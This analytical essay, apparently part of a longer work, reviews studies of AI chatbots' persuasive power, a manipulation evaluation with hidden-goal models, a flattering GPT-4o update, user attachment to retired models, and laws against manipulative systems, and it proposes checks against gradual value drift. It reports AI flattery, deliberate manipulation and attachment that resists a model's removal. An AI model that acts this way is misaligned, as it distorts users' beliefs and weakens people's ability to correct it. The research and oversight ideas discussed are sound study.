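In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates. Around national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The effects on preferences were larger than those of typical video adverts. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbot seemed to work better on people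 who had opposed its candidate, and factual arguments persuaded people more than talk of personality. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that the chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate, especially in support of right-wing positions. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

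### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

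| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results did not improve significantly.

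When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it lost its lead and did only as well as the coached debaters. Debaters had sent about 54 words every 95 seconds, while the AI had sent 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

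In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Conversations with AI can therefore affect what people do as well as their survey answers, at least when the stakes are small.

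### How much remains months later

In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift in the US election trial remained some weeks later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, usually about ten months, before asking participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

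Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections. That would bypass people's judgement, which is objectionable on the historical view of autonomy. But opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'.

A remaining effect of 1.9 points could still matter if conversations are frequent. Suppose a resident of the council's town talks to a chatbot that argues against the embankment once every ten months for ten years. If what remains of each conversation is permanent, the 12 conversations will move her by about 23 points. If it keeps fading at the same rate, she will never begin a conversation more than about 2.2 points from her original position. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the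 effect.

### Whether manipulation adds anything

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. They defined manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India on questions of public policy, finance and health.

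Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or not to deceive them. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to do so and in 8.8 per cent when not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other people or groups with more.

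These findings make it less likely that manipulative tactics explain why chatbots are persuasive on policy. They are only partly reassuring, because both versions hid their goals and, like the cards, presented only one side.

The results also varied by subject and country. On health, the version without manipulative instructions did less than the cards to strengthen views people already leaned towards. Participants in India often responded differently from those in the US and the UK. Akbulut and colleagues therefore advise testing a model in the settings where people will use it.

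### Influence on people who only wanted help

People who accept a writing assistant's suggestion for the end of a sentence may not think of it as an argument, as they would if they were debating a chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

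The experiment dates from the GPT-3 era. Its survey came straight after the writing, so it does not show whether the change lasted. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), research has found that slanted assistants can change people's minds on a range of social issues, often without their noticing.

The same could happen to a town official who drafts a report on the embankment with such an assistant. If the assistant keeps suggesting text about what residents need this year, the report will emphasize those needs, and the official may come to agree with that emphasis. Even council members who never used AI could then pick up the slant from a colleague they trust.

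Warnings seem to help only if they give people a reason to distrust the source. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found messages labelled as AI-written were no less persuasive than unlabelled ones. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. It was arguing for views held by most academic economists, so distrust also made people less receptive to arguments that were probably sound. A warning about party bias would also be of little use to the council, because its adviser is biased towards getting high ratings rather than towards a party.

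### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

These experiments all gave people a task, but Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured each conversation's potential to disempower the user by distorting her beliefs, value judgements or actions. They did not measure actual harm. For beliefs, this potential meant that Claude might distort how the user saw the world. For value judgements and actions, it meant that the user was leaving moral judgements or value-laden decisions to Claude.

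Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

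Flattery was the most common way Claude might have distorted beliefs. Claude confirmed what users already suspected, sometimes emphatically, and many came back with a more elaborate version of the same suspicion. It rarely made things up. In the conversations about values, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude often gave a firm verdict that few of them disputed.

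Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude drafted and then regretting it. They found no case in this sample of a value judgement that had become distorted, but they could count such a case only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation. They would therefore miss a council member whose priorities had changed and who was happy with the change.

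People can also ask for a verdict without changing their standards. Someone who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative may keep her standards for how partners should treat each other, and rely on Claude only to judge whether hers meets them. The potential to distort value judgements is therefore better evidence of dependence than of value change. Dependence may still matter over time, because people who leave hard moral choices to a chatbot get less practice at ranking their own values.

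The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about cannot explain all of the rise. New versions of Claude came out around June, but the people who left ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

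Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief rated their conversations more positively than average. Conversations with signs of actual distortion in values or actions got lower ratings than average, probably because those signs often included regret. User approval is therefore a poor safeguard against changes that people do not notice.

It is less clear how strongly training rewards such answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, then selected among its answers using a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for the answers this model preferred barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Developers' methods may therefore be less harmful than relying on raw user ratings, but this one did little to discourage disempowering answers.

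Anthropic was studying its own product here, and it used Claude to rate the transcripts. When checked, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one step of human ratings on the four-step severity scale. Because the behaviour is so rare, that level of agreement still leaves room for error. The researchers published their prompts so that others can run the same analysis on other assistants. Google DeepMind also tested its own model, but it measured how people responded as well as rating the model's behaviour.

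### From a changed opinion to a changed value

The persuasion trials are good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's opinion, and that a small part of the change can last for months. They are much weaker evidence about values. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which would change what people believe about a policy more directly than how they rank their priorities.

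The council's members are roughly right about the flood risk, so false claims about the river cannot explain their budget. Chatbots might have changed how often members thought about the river, or which considerations they treated as relevant. Asking members how much they agree with one policy would not show which of these changed.

People in the trials were also more attentive than they might be in daily life. In the 2026 trials on attitudes, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid. In the 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sustain such demanding political discussions outside a survey. But someone may use an assistant many times a day for years, and trust it more than she would a stranger in an experiment. The trials may therefore overstate the effect of one conversation and understate the effect of constant use.

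Competition could cancel out much of the influence. The experiments compared one persuader with none, whereas in an election each side can use a chatbot. If one moves a voter 10 points towards the embankment and another moves her 10 points away, she ends up where she began. But the effects cancel only if the chatbots disagree. Rahman and colleagues' three chatbots all moved people towards personal interests without being told to, and competition between companies would not correct a slant that their products share. Suppliers could also gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note.

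### What a study of lasting value change would need

A convincing study would measure people's priorities before they began using the assistant. It would ask them to make trade-offs on several subjects, including some the assistant never discussed. If a resident now gives less weight to the future, this should affect her choices about pensions and forests as well as floods. If only her view of the flood embankment has changed, she has probably changed an opinion rather than her values.

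Researchers would also need to ask people what they believe about the facts, to distinguish a change in priorities from a change in factual beliefs. They would randomly assign people to different assistants, none of them instructed to persuade, for at least several months, and then test people again after a long period without the assistant.

The studies closest to this scenario each lack an important part of it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports lasting effects, but from short conversations in which the researchers chose which way the chatbot would push people's values. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots were not told to push in any direction, but each participant used one for only a single dilemma.

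A long trial would be expensive, and people who have never used an assistant become harder to find as adoption spreads. As with feeds, it might be cheaper to compare towns that adopt assistants at different times, but researchers would need to survey residents and council members before the first contract begins.

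## Whether the people in charge could notice the change and undo it

The council could end its adviser's contract at any meeting. People who define lost control narrowly treat that power as decisive, and Shulman's argument that people would use better AI to reverse the damage also relies on it. But the power protects very little unless somebody in the town sees a reason to use it. The case for calling this lost control would be much weaker if members could spot the shift in their priorities and reverse it.

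Replacing the software would also not be enough to undo the change. Members could end the contract with one vote, but they would keep the priorities they had acquired while it ran. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm off did not measurably move opinions back.

### Approval from people who have changed

People's approval of a change they went through is weak evidence that the change was sound. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the town reasoned its way to the new budget and that its values drifted there. Nearly all the members would approve of the budget if they had reasoned their way to it, but also if their values had drifted, because coming to like the budget is part of the drift. The table uses made-up figures to compare the members' judgement with that of a panel from a town that has used little AI.

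| Who judges | Approves if the town reasoned | Approves if its values drifted | Chance that it reasoned, after approval | Chance that it drifted, after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members after ten years | 95% | 90% | 51% | 67% |
| Outside panel | 80% | 30% | 73% | 78% |

The members' approval raises the observer's estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent. Their regret would be better evidence, but they rarely feel it.

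People may also approve of the change because they remember choosing. Anthropic notes that users in the study by Sharma and colleagues had usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. A council member who requested every draft she voted for will likewise remember asking for them, and that memory will make the new priorities feel like her own.

Sharma and colleagues add that one distorted choice can lead to another, because people who act on values that aren't theirs end up in circumstances that suit those values. In the town, the engineers who understood the embankment might leave once the council stopped funding it. That would leave fewer people to bring up the embankment, and restoring it would cost more.

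### How OpenAI noticed a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched the first reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

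The fault came partly from training the model on users' approval. In training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

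Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but managers sided with the users, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The company's published standard for its models already discouraged flattery, but no pre-launch evaluation measured it.

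The users' approval was therefore misleading, and a few people with a trained sense of how the model should behave judged it more accurately. OpenAI promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when people later regret what pleased them at first, but not if their standards had changed, because they would then still be satisfied years later.

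The fault was also easy to see because the model's manner changed within two days, and users could remember how it had behaved the week before. If OpenAI had spread the same change over 50 small updates, each version would have seemed normal to someone used to the previous one. The town's priorities changed gradually like this, over ten years.

### The users who wanted it back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period and that their old conversations reopened in the new model. Users protested at once, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again, and promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal.

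Altman wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking this attachment for about a year, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). OpenAI began studying this in autumn 2024. The New York Times reports that OpenAI, which had never examined emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people.

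In the same post, which PC Gamer quotes, Altman said it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". Letting users define well-being respects their right to judge their own lives, but it means that a user whose definition had shifted along with her habits would not count as having been nudged away from her well-being.

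Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Users complained of losing a choice in a large share of the posts, and one called picking whom to talk to "a basic right". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how many users felt the same.

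For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. During that period, users were also objecting to changes OpenAI had made to the service around GPT-4o. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users gave other reasons in their posts too, including doubts that the newer models were adequate replacements.

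On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) points out that 0.1 per cent of 800 million users is 800,000 people. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because GPT-4o required a subscription after August 2025 (Windows Central, *It Makes Me Uneasy*).

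More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and some users in China reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors (National Herald, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*). Others tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This time OpenAI did not give way, though business and education customers kept the model inside their custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

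The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. A Chinese press account, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a new proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model for others to run. Supporters faced another loss on 23 October, when OpenAI was due to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o still available to software developers.

### What the episode is evidence for

Someone who thinks formal authority is enough can point out that OpenAI spotted a fault in a model within days and reversed it. The company later retired the model despite an organised campaign to keep it, and most users moved on.

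A skeptic could reply that OpenAI's staff reversed the update, not the users who had liked it. Users pushed the other way, and their protest overturned the removal of GPT-4o in a day. OpenAI could also overrule them because it didn't need their votes, but in the council's town, residents whose priorities have changed elect members whose priorities have changed too.

The episode is weaker evidence that AI changed people's values. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted the August version, which they had used after OpenAI withdrew the most flattering one. Someone who had always wanted patient company and found it in GPT-4o had become attached to the model without changing her values. To show that the model had changed its users' values, researchers would have needed to know what those users cared about before its release in May 2024.

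The meaning of the protest is also uncertain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety concern. The paper treats the campaign as grief rather than a reasoned judgement that the newer models were worse. It also tested the complaint that the newer models were colder, and did not find that empathy was what had changed.

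This check is useful because it examines the models and does not rely on anyone's feelings about them. Without it, people could use the attachment theory to dismiss every objection to removing a system as a symptom of its influence, even when users had good reasons to object. Many of those users had built working routines around GPT-4o and lost them overnight, and Altman himself called the sudden removal a mistake.

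Some people know that a model has changed them and approve. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral that about 200 people held in San Francisco in August 2025 for Claude 3, a retired Anthropic model. One speaker said that perhaps everything they were came from listening to it. If sincere, such a person would pass a test of whether people endorse the change on reflection, but would also be among the least likely to ask for it to be undone.

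### Laws against manipulative and addictive systems

Governments can act on influence that users like, because regulators need not share the users' tastes. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when these techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

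The ban fits a chatbot built to frighten pensioners into buying something, but it fits the council's case badly. A court would have trouble finding a technique to prohibit, because nobody designed the town's feed to mislead and members could see everything it showed them. The harm also may not come until a flood 20 years later.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users with points for watching videos, because it feared the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app broke the law through features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and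 personalised recommendations.

In the TikTok Lite case, officials noticed a design and reversed it within four months. They could do so because the reward scheme was new and few Europeans had grown used to it. The measurable result, the end of the scheme, doesn't show whether its users' wants had changed or recovered.

Australia went further, and since 10 December 2025 it has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. It passed the law because of concern about children's mental health and the pull of recommended content. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't show how many children lost access, since some could have held several accounts or opened new ones.

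The law may help researchers detect value change mainly by giving them groups to compare. Children who turn 16 in 2030 should have spent less of their childhood on these feeds than those who turned 16 in 2025, and researchers could ask whether the two groups rank their priorities differently. But much else will have changed in those five years, including the chatbots that the children use instead.

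China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services address users' attachment to them. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 told providers not to design services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. This can interrupt a habit, but a user who approves of her attachment will probably dismiss the reminder.

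The same draft told providers to use training data consistent with "core socialist values". A state that protects people from one source of influence over their values can strengthen another, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. The EU's ban avoids some of this danger because it concerns the technique rather than the resulting opinion, but for the same reason it does not cover slow drift in people's values.

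### Whether AI-shaped opinion has changed a formal decision

The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 comes close to an example. People who had grown attached to the model by using it persuaded OpenAI to reverse its decision to withdraw it. But OpenAI is a company responding to customers, and the customers also had ordinary complaints, such as disrupted routines and a lack of notice. Nobody can say whether these complaints alone would have persuaded OpenAI.

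To establish that AI changed a public decision, someone would have to show that it shifted people's opinions, that the shift reached the decision-makers, and that they would otherwise have decided differently. The experiments on feeds and chatbots have shown the first for single issues, but none traced the shift through to a law, a budget or a verdict. The AI-generated peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues studied come closer, because reviews inform decisions on papers, but they don't show that anyone's opinion changed.

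Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. Researchers could fairly easily count the phrases characteristic of AI writing in those speeches. But to find out whether an assistant changed a member's vote, they would need to know how the member would have voted without it. An assistant's influence is more likely to matter when a vote is close, but it is no easier to prove, because any of a dozen influences could have decided the result.

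### Checks and how they could fail

A town could compare its residents with similar people who have had little exposure to AI. OpenAI's A/B test made this kind of comparison, but it failed because the company measured whether users liked the new model. The town should therefore compare how people weigh the present against the future, not how satisfied they are.

Small shifts in values are hard to detect early. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual level of significance, a survey needs about 6,300 people in each group. If the difference grows by 0.05 every three months, about 390 people in each group would be enough after a year, and about 63 after two and a half years. A small town may detect the drift only once it is large. The comparison group may also be drifting because of indirect exposure to AI.

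Recording the town's values in advance would let later members compare their own values with the earlier ones. Chin and colleagues recommend this to individuals. OpenAI had such a record in its published standard, but nobody tested the flattering update against it, so the update was released. The record still helped afterwards, because the company could call the behaviour a fault by a standard it had set before users gave their ratings.

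A council's record should state trade-offs, such as how much street repair the town would give up to halve the risk of a flood. A promise to "care for future residents" is too vague, because members could claim to have kept it whatever their priorities were. The record should trigger a public review rather than bind the council, because a binding record would stop the town from learning from experience.

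The timing of the review matters too. Suppose that each year a tenth of the residents who still hold the earlier priorities adopt the new ones. The share who hold the earlier priorities would be 53 per cent after six years and 48 per cent after seven. If the review took place in year five, residents who wanted the embankment back could restore it by an ordinary vote. In year ten, they would first have to win back enough of the others to form a majority.

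Confirming major decisions after a delay works best against influence that fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, most of the AI's effect had faded after about ten months. A council that voted on a sewer contract soon after conversations with such an AI, and again ten months later, would be largely free of the effect at the second vote. But if members kept using the same assistant during the delay, the second vote would be no more independent than the first. The delay is also too short to reveal drift over ten years, and waiting would be dangerous in an emergency.

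Officials could also track how often they overrule AI advice. A low rate could mean that they are careless or that they agree with the advice. RAND's Boudreaux would also track how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of task the AI system handles. If officials now approve in five minutes what used to take an evening, carelessness becomes the more likely explanation.

The town clerk could test whether members pass drafts because they agree with them or because they don't read them carefully, by occasionally planting a mistake, such as counting the cost of a bridge twice. If members catch the mistake but pass a draft without any flood defence, they probably agree with that draft, and the town should check its recorded values to see whether they always did. Setting a target for how often members overrule advice would make the measure unreliable, because they could meet the target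 by rejecting trivial items.

Finally, the council could ask an independently built model for a second budget. Where the two budgets differed, members would see a choice that a single adviser might have left out. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that nothing was left out, because models from different makers can share a slant, as Rahman and colleagues' three chatbots did. Even research on AI influence can lack an independent model. Wu, for example, used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts about GPT-4o.

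A second adviser also helps only if someone reads its budget with an open mind. Members who now think a council's first duty is to current residents could compare a draft that includes an embankment with one that doesn't, and choose the one without it every year. The council might therefore do better to have a person defend the embankment, such as an officer it cannot dismiss for doing so, and require members to answer her in public.
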